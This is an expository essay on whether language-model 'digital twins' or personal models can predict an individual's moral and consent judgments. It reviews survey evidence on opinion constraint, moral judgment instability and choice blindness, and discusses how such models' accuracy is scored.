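Of the 1,083 people who agreed at the start, 762 (70%) refused at least once when told of particular uses. Probably fewer had a settled objection, because each person had seven chances to refuse. If people refused at random one time in ten, about 52% would refuse at least one of the seven uses. The falls in overall willingness are better evidence of real objections, since random changes of mind would go in both directions. But the falls may partly reflect the wording, which warned respondents that some research might conflict with their beliefs and mentioned drawbacks such as the government developing its own weapons.

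An earlier survey of 683 Michigan residents found much less resistance (Tomlinson, Kaplowitz and Faulkner, 2014, *Do People Care What's Done with Their Biobanked Tissue?*). Descriptions of morally troubling projects reduced the number willing to give broad consent and the confidence of those who stayed willing, but more than 85% remained willing. Both surveys found that some people who agree in general would refuse particular uses, but it is unclear how many.

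A model might predict such objections from a donor's other opinions. In the national survey, De Vries and colleagues found that other opinions predicted objections to some uses. For abortion research, the odds of being willing were about a tenth as high among people who wanted abortion always illegal as among those who wanted it always legal. But neither political views nor views on abortion predicted objections to patents and profits. People who worried about privacy were less willing to give blanket consent in the first place, but their worries did not reliably predict an objection to company profits. So if Ruth refused the insurer to protect her privacy, her refusal is weak evidence of how she would answer the drug company. De Vries and colleagues warn that responses varied too much between the seven uses for anyone to infer responses to other uses.

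The same survey also allows a rough test of whether people's own consent answers predict what they judge acceptable for everyone. In *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (2016), De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues asked respondents to judge five consent policies. Blanket consent was unacceptable to 43.6%, and asking donors about every study to 43.0%. A third of the people who had been willing to give blanket consent themselves called it unacceptable as a policy, and about a third of the unwilling called it acceptable.

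Suppose a model predicted that people find the policy acceptable if they would give blanket consent and unacceptable otherwise. By the survey's counts, it would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 56% for predicting "acceptable" for everyone. Knowing a person's consent answer therefore adds about ten percentage points of accuracy, even though both questions are about the same consent rule. Some respondents may have changed their minds after the consent question, since they read about the seven uses before judging the policies.

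How many uses a respondent objected to was a better clue to their opinion of the policies than which uses they objected to. On average, people who thought blanket consent was the worst policy had been unwilling in 3.57 of the seven cases, compared with 2.07 for people who thought study-by-study consent was the worst. This looks more like general wariness than a specific principle. A model could use that wariness to predict that a donor will want more control, without identifying what worries her.

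### How people weigh several considerations

Surveys like these mostly record what people choose. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans to find out how they decide. Participants imagined helping a hospital set rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which facts about patients should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained why. The profiles listed the years of life the patient would gain, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

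Most participants thought waiting time should count, but they disagreed about why. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need. Others saw it as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, or thought it only fair to help those who had waited longest. These reasons usually favour the same patient. But if someone has waited for years in fairly good health, fairness still favours that patient and urgency doesn't. A model that learned only that a participant values waiting time would have the same problem as a model of Ruth.

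Participants also combined facts in ways that a weighted sum can't represent. In a weighted sum, like the model fitted to choices about self-driving cars, every extra dependant adds the same amount to a patient's score. But one participant cared only whether a patient had any dependants, because the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. No single weight can make the first dependant count for a lot and any others for nothing. A model that learned its weight from patients with one dependant or none would greatly overrate a patient with five.

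Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds like this or transformed a fact in some other way. Several ignored small differences. Two thought dependants mattered only if they, or the patient, were young, and another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. For hard choices, some picked the most important fact and decided by it, while others awarded points to each patient. Four changed their minds as they talked, and six were unsure of their judgments, perhaps because they hadn't formed a view before the interview.

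Keswani and colleagues conclude that weighted sums are hard to justify for moral decisions. They suggest combining them with if-then rules fitted to each person and supplementing surveys with short interviews. But when shown five descriptions of decision strategies, many participants chose assigning weights and adding them up as the closest to their own, although they couldn't give exact weights. The study is also small, and the two pairs that every participant judged came from earlier research that had found them especially difficult. A weighted sum might still predict easier choices well, but it is risky to apply it to cases unlike the ones it learned from.

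A principle about an act may not settle many cases either, because people judge the same act differently in different circumstances. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tried to learn which circumstances matter. They collected 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. Each of 101 participants, mostly French or Spanish, then responded to 50 scenarios with blame, support or neither.

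Their system, called COMETH, first has a language model reduce each scenario to its central act. Software then takes the scenarios about one act and groups those that received similar judgments. It measures the difference between a scenario and a group with this formula:

D = Σ p(r) log( p(r) / q(r) )

Here p(r) is the share of people who gave judgment r to the scenario, q(r) is the same share for the group, and the sum covers all three judgments. D is zero when the shares match. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night. About 59% of respondents supported him, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. In the closest group, the shares were 59%, 33% and 8%. D is therefore about 0.06, below the system's limit of 0.12, so the scenario joins that group. If no group were close enough, the system would start a new one.

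Next, a language model lists the circumstances that scenarios in each group share, such as an armed attacker or a patient's explicit consent. Finally, a statistical model learns how much weight to give each circumstance, uses the weights to place a new scenario in a group, and predicts that group's most common judgment. COMETH matched the majority judgment in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the same language models judged the scenarios directly.

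The comparison makes COMETH look better than it should, since guessing at random among three answers would be right a third of the time. One of the three language models often failed to return any of the permitted answers, and the largest scored about 45% without COMETH. When listing the circumstances, the language model also seems to have had the test scenarios, already grouped by human judgment, which would make the test easier.

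Still, the result suggests that a model with enough examples can learn which circumstances change people's judgment of an act. Morlat and colleagues had about 840 judgments for each act, whereas Ruth has given four answers in all. COMETH also predicted the majority's view, which may differ from an individual's. Each new scenario involved an act it had already learned about, so the study did not test whether what it learned about lying would help it with stealing.

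### From one domain to another

Ruth's answers can extend to new domains only if her opinions on different subjects are related. Converse calls this "constraint" and defines it as the success we would have in predicting a person's further attitudes from one we already know. He measured it in 1958 among candidates for the US Congress and a cross-section of the public. Both groups gave their views on domestic issues, such as federal housing and aid to education, and on foreign ones, such as economic aid. On his scale, 0 means two opinions are unrelated and 1 means they are perfectly associated.

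| Average association | Congressional candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |

For both groups, the association between a domestic and a foreign opinion was about half as strong as that between two domestic ones. The public's opinions within a domain were also slightly less connected than the candidates' opinions across domains. Converse thinks people mostly learn which views go together from others, in ready-made packages, and that people who follow politics closely absorb more of these packages. People who write about politics are probably more like the candidates than like the public, so a language model trained on their writing may overestimate how closely an ordinary person's opinions are connected.

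Even a correctly identified principle may not predict what a person thinks about a particular case. Converse cites research by Prothro and Grigg in which Americans widely supported general statements about freedom, democracy and tolerance, but much less often supported applying them directly to specific cases. He thinks people sincerely hold both opinions and don't notice that one bears on the other. Ruth might likewise believe that nobody should profit from a gift, but see nothing wrong with a charity shop selling donated clothes.

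Later researchers have argued that Converse was too pessimistic. In *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, Freeze and Montgomery (2015) argue that the public's opinions are more stable and coherent than the standard account suggests. Part of the dispute is about measurement, because people's opinions look less connected than they are when people answer carelessly or misread a question.

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, separate these possibilities. They used a survey that asked Americans about 13 policies in January 2014 and again in late February. Of 1,137 people in the first round, 513 also took part in the second. The model divides each answer into three parts:

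Yᵢⱼₜ = βⱼθᵢ + νᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

Yᵢⱼₜ is how far person i leans one way or the other on issue j in round t. θᵢ is the person's position on a single ideological scale, and βⱼ is how strongly opinions on the issue depend on that position. νᵢⱼ is the part of the person's leaning on the issue that stays the same in both rounds but that their other views don't predict. εᵢⱼₜ is the part that changes from one round to the next.

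On average, the ideological scale accounted for 14% of the variation in answers, stable leanings on single issues for 42%, and instability for 45% (figures are rounded). Many people had firm views on immigration and marijuana, for example, that their other opinions did little to predict. Adding a second ideological scale raised the share that ideology explained to 24% and left instability unchanged. Even then, more than half of the stable variation was specific to single issues. As in Converse's data, politicians were more predictable. On the issues both groups were asked about, one scale explained 55% of the variation among state legislators and 15% among citizens.

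These figures don't set a strict limit for personal models, because one or two scales are a crude summary of a person, and an interview might reveal why someone favours legal marijuana. The questions were about public policy, not consent or private morality, and nobody seems to have made the same calculation for those topics. But four consent answers contain much less information than a dozen policy opinions, so a narrow model would probably do worse.

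Opinions can also go together without a principle behind them. Converse distinguished the static constraint he measured from dynamic constraint, in which a change in one opinion leads a person to change related ones. If a shared principle held two opinions together, persuading someone to abandon the principle should affect both. Coppock and Green (2022) found no dynamic constraint even in a sample of political elites, whose opinions were consistent in the static sense. They suggest that elites may be consistent partly because other people are more likely to chide them when they aren't. If so, a model that learned which views usually go together could predict elites' opinions well but be wrong about why elites hold them, and so about what they would think if one view changed.

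People do sometimes make their opinions more consistent when they think about them. Converse describes an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered logically related statements through a long questionnaire for students without pointing out the connection. When the students answered the questionnaire again a week later, their answers contradicted each other less. Asking Ruth about the drug company, the voice recordings and the promise might similarly lead her to a principle she did not hold when she gave her first four answers.

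## What counts as the person's own belief

If a series of questions can lead Ruth to a new principle, her answer to the last question may depend on what the biobank asked before it. A personal model might then give the answer she would have given last month instead of the one she gives today. Anyone who calls the model accurate has to specify which of her possible answers it was meant to match.

### Four targets

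A model could aim to give Ruth's current answer, which is what she would say if asked now. It could instead aim for her reflective answer, which she would give after thinking the question through, or her implied answer, which follows from principles she accepts, even if she hasn't noticed that it does. It could also aim for her earlier belief, the view she held at some past date, such as the day she enrolled.

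These usually agree on easy questions. But suppose the biobank wants to know when it may give a company samples from donors who have died. When Ruth enrolled, she thought it never should, because people ought to leave the dead alone. Since then her father has died, and she was touched that the hospital consulted the family before keeping any tissue. If someone asked her now, she would say the family should decide. Yet she also accepts the principle that nobody may use a person's body without that person's permission, which implies that the company may have samples only from donors who agreed while alive. If she spent an evening on the question, she would notice the conflict, realise that few donors think to leave such instructions, and settle on letting the company use a sample unless the donor had objected.

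| Target | When may a company use a dead donor's sample? |
|---|---|
| Earlier belief | Never |
| Current answer | If the family agrees |
| Implied answer | Only if the donor agreed while alive |
| Reflective answer | Unless the donor objected while alive |

A model that predicts "if the family agrees" is right about one target and wrong about three. The data developers use to build a model may also favor one target over another. A model built from years of old emails leans toward the person's earlier beliefs, and one built from a written list of principles leans toward the answer those principles imply. Survey researchers mostly score their models against current answers, which they can collect with another questionnaire. Doctors can't give a questionnaire to a patient in a coma, so a P4 would have to predict either what she used to believe or what she would say if she woke up and learned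 of her condition.

Ruth's principle may imply an answer she would never accept. Philosophers often test a principle by checking what it implies about particular cases. A person who dislikes the result can change her view of the case or give up the principle, and Ruth loosened hers.

The reflective answer has a different problem, because reflection has no natural end. Ruth might reach another conclusion after one more evening of thought or a talk with a different friend. What someone thinks after reflection can also depend on how the cases are displayed. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. People first judged the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs, typically by one or two points on a six-point scale. When they judged all the cases again, those who saw the cases on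 separate screens, as before, fully removed 38% of their inconsistencies, while those who saw each pair on one screen fully removed 52%.

Across all the groups, 30% of the inconsistencies remained unchanged, including some that people had acknowledged. Perhaps those people saw a moral difference that the researchers didn't. Whatever the reason, a model that makes Ruth's views consistent may make them more consistent than she would after thinking hard. It would also have to guess which of two conflicting judgments she would give up.

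### Whether there is a belief before the question

All this assumes that Ruth has a view for the model to find, but she may never have thought about dead donors. On one account, she can believe something without having considered it, because a belief is a disposition to agree with a claim, act on it and be surprised if it turns out false. Ruth has never wondered whether a biobank may sell donors' addresses to burglars, but she would say no at once and be appalled to learn that hers had done it. It would be odd to say that she had no opinion until someone asked. If people believed only what they had consciously considered, they would believe very little.

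But the question about dead donors takes thought, unlike the burglar question. Ruth could work out that 17 times 24 is 408, but she doesn't believe it until she has done so. Her view on dead donors may be similar, except that her moral considerations could lead to several answers.

The rival account is that people often construct an answer when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The best argument for it is that answers change with things that shouldn't affect a belief someone already has, such as the order of the questions or the day of the week. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) takes this view of morality in general. In two experiments, participants learned new moral rules from feedback on their decisions. Their preferences shifted toward the new rules when applying them led to utilitarian choices, meaning those with the best overall consequences. The paper concludes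 that people's idea of morality is continually under construction. But someone who thinks beliefs are dispositions can accept that teaching changes people's views, so these experiments are weaker evidence than answers that change without any teaching.

Even those changes could be mistakes, because people misread questions, get tired and tick the wrong box. And if Ruth constructs her answer from the same loyalties and fears each time, she may keep giving the same answer. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) notes that whether an attitude is stored or created on the spot implies little about how stable it is. A model might therefore correctly predict what Ruth would say about dead donors before she has any belief about them, much as a friend might predict what she would order in a restaurant she has never visited. Reporting that prediction as something she already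 believes would be a mistake. How predictable such answers can be depends partly on how often people give the same answer when asked again.

### Asking the same person again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas about causing one death to save several others. In one, poisonous gas is leaking toward five workers, and a switch would send it to a room with one worker instead. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). They rated the same acts again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed so the stories would seem less familiar.

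On average, 14% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other on a given dilemma. The figure was 20% for the gas leak and 8% for a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient to supply organs to five others. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, and reversals were rarely small shifts around the middle. A little over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgments, but only about one in twenty reversed more than two.

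Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round to check whether people had changed their answers because they had thought harder during the week, which would give the later answer a good claim to be their real view. Those who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse one again, which doesn't suggest they were settling on a considered opinion. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. The researchers concede that people might answer more steadily in real life, and that some of the instability may be measurement error. The surgeon's case, for example, had the fewest reversals but the largest, at 4.6 points on average, and some of those may have come from people who misread the scale.

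Choices about which patient should get a kidney are similarly unstable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analyzed 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. In each session they made 60 choices between two imaginary patients, described by eight facts such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and less steady when the facts were more evenly balanced. People who took longer to choose were slightly less stable, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

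Many participants also changed how they chose, relying increasingly on the one fact that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues give two possible reasons. Participants may have grown tired and begun to ignore the other facts, in which case a model should follow their earlier choices. Or practice may have helped them work out what they cared about, in which case it should follow the later ones. The researchers can't tell which happened from the choices alone, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

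When Ruth is torn on a question, "what she would say if asked now" may not have a single answer. If she would agree on four days out of five, the best prediction is an 80% chance that she agrees. Even a perfect model would be wrong one day in five if it had to answer yes or no, so researchers often compare a model's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers.

### Defending an answer one did not give

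Asking people for reasons is less reliable than it sounds. Hall and colleagues stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements on current issues from the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

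The questionnaire was rigged to reverse some of the participants' answers. Some statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered the same statements with their meaning reversed. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and came off. Their ratings stayed on the page, so someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed with permitting it. The researcher then asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

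Participants accepted just over half of the reversed answers, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. These figures leave out anyone who said, after the researchers explained the trick, that the statement had felt wrong. Three raters then read the participants' explanations without knowing their original ratings. By the raters' unanimous judgment, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had a strong opinion on the statement, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when they had marked 1 or 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

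Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. It seems to favor the constructed view, since a person with a settled belief about surveillance ought to notice herself arguing against it. But the participants also had their own pen marks as strong evidence of what they thought. *Depolarizing American voters*, a later study of the effect, suggests that people treat their survey responses as their own behaviour and infer the reasons for it. Someone who does this may have had a belief of her own and overruled it because the marked page seemed more reliable than her memory.

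People may also notice more than they admit. In the first of two experiments in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer. In eight trials, the screen then showed the rejected photograph as if they had chosen it. Only ten people objected the first time this happened, but 31 correctly identified that trial after the researchers explained the switches. In all, 33 of the 41 had apparently noticed switches they didn't report at the time. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the switches were part of the experiment. Of the ten who never objected, eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also grew larger on switched trials they hadn't objected to.

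This weakens the claim that people are blind to their own choices, though it may not carry over fully to moral opinions, because a photograph is easier to recognise than a reversed sentence, which can differ from the original by one word. In a second experiment with black-and-white photographs of faces, participants later identified only 43% of the switches. Hall and colleagues had also given people several chances to admit that they had noticed something, but this revealed only about 4% of the reversals. Some participants in the park probably noticed a reversal and kept quiet out of politeness, but nobody knows how many.

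Another experiment gives some support to each side. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) had 118 people mark their views on 12 Swedish political issues on a tablet, which secretly moved three of the marks to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected 58% of the moved answers, on average placing the new mark within 10 points of the original on a 100-point scale. That suggests a fairly stable opinion, or at least a good memory for where the mark had been. People were more likely to correct an answer if their original had been more extreme, but their ratings of the issue's importance and their own confidence didn't clearly predict correction. If the result holds for moral questions, developers should give more weight to how extreme Ruth's answer is than to how sure she says she is.

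False feedback can also change what people think afterwards. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that people's political views shifted toward answers they had never given. According to *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, the shift remained about a week later and was clearest in people who had been free to explain "their" answer at length. This doesn't prove that they missed the switch, because arguing for a position can persuade even someone who is only playing along. But a personal model that presents a wrong answer to Ruth as her own might have the same effect.

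### Discovering and shaping one's values

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose using a personal model to influence its user openly and, they hope, to the user's benefit. Their system, iSAGE, would be a language model fine-tuned on material the user selects, such as reflections on ethical topics, social media posts and conversations about moral dilemmas. When asked for advice, it would describe what someone who had made the user's past choices seems to value most and what they would probably do now. It would also give its confidence level and list the evidence, so that the user could accept or reject the description.

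Giubilini and colleagues base their proposal on the view that a person's values are fairly stable in the short and medium term, but that her choices and circumstances reshape them over longer periods. This combines the view of some philosophers that each person has a fairly stable true self to discover with the view of others that people create themselves by choosing which of their conflicting desires to stand by. Giubilini and colleagues add that people can learn what they value by inferring it from what they have done, as well as by looking inward. Friends sometimes notice a pattern first. A model with years of records might also detect such patterns, and could correct for people's tendency to remember their past choices in a flattering light.

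They give the example of Alex, who cares deeply about her family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. From her calendar and email, iSAGE could show her that the gaps between visits to her parents are growing, and that career seems to have overtaken family in the past year. Alex could then book a visit, or decide that she accepts the change. Before she decides, there may be no fact about which she "really" values more, and so no correct answer for a model to predict.

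This is why helping someone understand her values is a different aim from predicting her answer. Suppose a model infers from Ruth's refusal of the insurer that she puts privacy above medical progress and would therefore refuse the drug company. Ruth reads this and realises that she distrusts insurers in particular and would gladly help to develop a cancer drug. The prediction was wrong, but it helped her understand something about herself that her four answers didn't reveal.

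Ruth's agreement would be just as hard to interpret. Endorsement is a person's acceptance of an answer after seeing it and the reasons for it. If Ruth endorses the model's answer, she may have recognised a view she already held or adopted it while reading, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that she might not be able to tell which. Her endorsement would therefore not show that the model had been right about her beforehand, though on the view that people partly create their values, it could still make the answer hers from then on.

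Nobody has tested iSAGE, and its designers acknowledge it could do harm. A committed environmentalist might give up the cause after learning how far she falls short of her ideals. The system might also weaken people's authority over who they are, and its forecasts might come true because users believed them. If developers want one model both to predict Ruth's views and to help her examine them, they would at least need to record her answer before showing her the model's.

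## Accuracy on new survey questions

If the biobank records Ruth's answer about the drug company before it runs her model, it can check whether the model predicts her answer correctly. One match would prove little, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Researchers therefore build models of hundreds or thousands of people, withhold some of each person's answers and have the models predict them. In the largest tests, the models were right fairly often, but models that knew nothing about the individual were sometimes right almost as often. How good a result looks depends heavily on how the researchers score it and what they compare it with.

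### Measuring agreement

When people answer on a numerical scale, researchers usually give a model credit for coming close:

accuracy = 1 − (average of |h − m|) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

Here h is the person's answer and m is the model's prediction. A perfect prediction scores 1. A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so a model that predicts 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

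A model can score well on this measure without being able to tell people apart. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate how strongly they feel a lack of control. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4.

| | First person | Second person | Accuracy | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2 | 4 | | |
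| Model A | 3 | 3 | 0.83 | No |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 0.83 | Yes |

Both models are off by one point each time, but only model B predicts that the second person feels less in control than the first. Researchers measure this with the correlation across people:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² )

In this formula, hᵢ and mᵢ are the real and predicted answers for person i, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over everyone. The result is 1 when the predictions and real answers have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Model B scores 1. Model A predicts the same answer for everyone, so the formula divides by zero. Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0.

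Correlation has a limitation too, because it doesn't penalize model B for making both predictions a point too high. A biobank deciding which donors to contact first would mainly need the predictions to rank donors correctly. If it meant to act on the predictions themselves, it would also need accurate values, since a one-point error could turn a refusal into a yes.

Some researchers count only exact matches, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 scores nothing. Others give partial credit for near misses, so percentages from the two methods aren't comparable. Random answers scored 35% in Park and colleagues' main test, which required exact matches, and 63% in the tests by Peng and colleagues, which rewarded near misses. With either method, a score means little without a baseline. In De Vries and colleagues' national survey, 68% of respondents were willing to give blanket consent, so a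 model that predicted "willing" for everyone would have been 68% accurate.

A third measure, normalized accuracy, accounts for people's inconsistency. It is the model's accuracy divided by the person's test-retest consistency, which is how often the person gives the same answer when asked again later. If a model matches 60% of Ruth's answers and she repeats 80% of them, its normalized accuracy is 0.75. A score of 1 means the model matches her answers as often as she repeats them.

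Normalized accuracy can be higher than 1. Suppose Ruth is torn about a request and would agree to it on four days out of five. Her answers on two separate days would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicted "yes" would be right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy would be about 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68). The more important problem is that a model that has no information about her can score well above zero.

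### Two encouraging results

The best-known result comes from Park and colleagues' simulations of 1,052 American adults, which initially used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models built from two-hour interviews had a normalized accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, and adding the participants' other survey answers raised it to 0.86. Normalized accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by how consistently participants answered when they retook the survey two weeks later. The 2026 revision reports higher scores with Claude Opus 5.5.

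| Material in the prompt | Exact matches (Opus 5.5) | Normalized (Opus 5.5) | Normalized (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Participants' own second answers | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched people's answers 59.3% of the time, a normalized accuracy of about 0.75. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 0.75 to 1, where 1 is people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Models given demographics score barely above the bottom of that range. Models given interviews get about halfway up it, and those given interviews plus survey answers get about two-thirds of the way. Personal information does improve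 accuracy, but by less than "92% as accurate as the person" suggests.

Predictions from interviews were about 4 percentage points more accurate with Opus than with GPT-4o, and so were predictions from demographics alone. With either model, interview-based predictions were about 9 points more accurate than demographic ones, so the improvement did not come from better use of the interviews. Opus may simply have learned more about how Americans answer surveys.

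Park and colleagues also tried a standard statistical method that uses no language model. For each question, they trained it on other participants' answers, and it then predicted a participant's answer from their demographics and other survey answers. It matched 72.6% of answers, about the same as Opus with the interviews and surveys. When trained on 200 people's answers, it matched 69.8%, about the same as Opus with the interviews. So if the biobank already had a few hundred detailed donor questionnaires, it might do as well by asking 200 donors about a drug company as by interviewing every donor for two hours. Unlike the statistical method, the language model can attempt a question nobody has answered yet. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of this kind, although they designed the study and collected the data before then.

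*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar ratio from a different kind of record. Its 2,058 American participants each spent about two and a half hours on personality tests, reasoning problems, financial choices and other questions. The researchers withheld 88 answers per person. Forty were decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price, and the rest came from 16 experiments on biases in human judgment. With credit for near misses, the models were 71.7% accurate and people's own consistency was 81.7%, giving a normalized accuracy of about 0.88.

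Random answers were 59.2% accurate in the same test, a normalized accuracy of 0.72. The models' accuracy was a little over halfway between that baseline and people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Toubia and colleagues didn't compare the models with ones given only demographics, so their result doesn't show how much the hundreds of other answers contributed.

The average also hid some large errors. One question asked whether participants would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to protect against a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it. About 45% of participants refused it, compared with 4% of their models. On another question, about 45% of participants supported more deportations, while 74% of the models opposed them. If the models had been deciding whether to consent to a medical procedure, an error as large as the vaccine one would have meant agreeing on behalf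 of hundreds of people who would have refused.

### New questions for the same people

Four of the Twin-2K-500 researchers then joined a larger team for a harder test, which Peng and colleagues call a mega-study. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, misinformation, luxury goods and political donations, and 1,784 people took part. The studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers had committed in advance to the 164 outcomes they would measure and the main ways of scoring them. Some studies used established experiments, but others used new questions and materials that could not have been in the base model's training data.

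Each person's model was GPT-4.1 with that person's full Twin-2K-500 record in its prompt, about 128,000 characters of questions and answers. The researchers compared it with the same model given less information, and with random answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
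| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The base model got most of the way without knowing anything about anyone. It accounts for 88% of the full record's improvement over random answers. Demographics added a little, and the remaining answers added 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance. (The model without personal information still has a small positive correlation because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.)

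The full record did improve the correlation, from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197. The personal answers helped the models predict who would score higher than whom, even though the predictions were no closer to people's actual answers on average. But the correlation is still weak, since the predictions account for about 4% of the variation between people (0.197 squared).

That average covers a wide range. The example with 2 and 4 came from a question about feeling a lack of control. On that question, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The full record made the model much better at telling people apart, but a biobank that looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the record was almost useless for that question.

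Peng and colleagues' correlations show that the models did relatively well on questions about personality, conflict and helping others. They did worse on political questions and on those where one answer sounds more respectable, apparently because they tended to give the respectable answer. Many moral questions have such an answer, so this is a bad sign for a model of Ruth's moral views, though the good results on helping others are encouraging.

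The team also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. The best correlation, from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off, was still only 0.232. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the participants' own inconsistency.

### Why the results look so different

The mega-study's models were slightly more accurate than the earlier Twin-2K-500 models, at 74.8% against 71.7%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions differed, but nothing in them suggests that the models got worse. The Twin-2K-500 result looked encouraging compared with random guessing and people's own consistency, while the mega-study result looked disappointing compared with a model that knew only 14 facts about each person.

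The correlations differ partly because researchers calculate them in two ways. Peng and colleagues measure how well the model ranks people on each question. For personality and the economic games, Park and colleagues' main figures measure how well the model predicts each person's pattern of answers across several questions. The second task is much easier. In the Twin-2K-500 data, for example, the average score is 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism, so a model that predicts this pattern for everybody will be roughly right about most people without knowing anything about them.

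Park and colleagues' revision includes both calculations for two of their tests. One measures the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The other is a set of five games in which participants decided how to share or invest small sums of real money.

| Source of predictions | Within each person, across questions | Across people, on each question |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, Big Five | 0.83 | 0.56 |
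| People's own second answers, Big Five | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Demographics, games | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Interview, games | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| People's own second choices, games | 0.90 | 0.44 |

On the games, the correlation was 0.56 within each person but 0.04 across people. The models could predict which games tend to bring out larger sums, but could barely predict which participants would be generous. Demographics gave better results than interviews on the within-person measure and worse results on the across-person measure, so the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about whether personal information helps.

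This explains only part of the gap. On General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", the interview-based models' correlation across people was about 0.57. Park and colleagues' estimation method tends to give somewhat higher figures than an ordinary correlation, but 0.57 is still far above 0.197.

Another possible reason is overlap between the record and the test. Peng and colleagues complained that nobody could fully evaluate the original interview results without knowing how closely the test questions resembled the interview. Park and colleagues have since compared every survey question with every interview question (54,694 pairs) and removed 27 survey questions that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year. Keeping those questions would have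 raised interview-based accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%.

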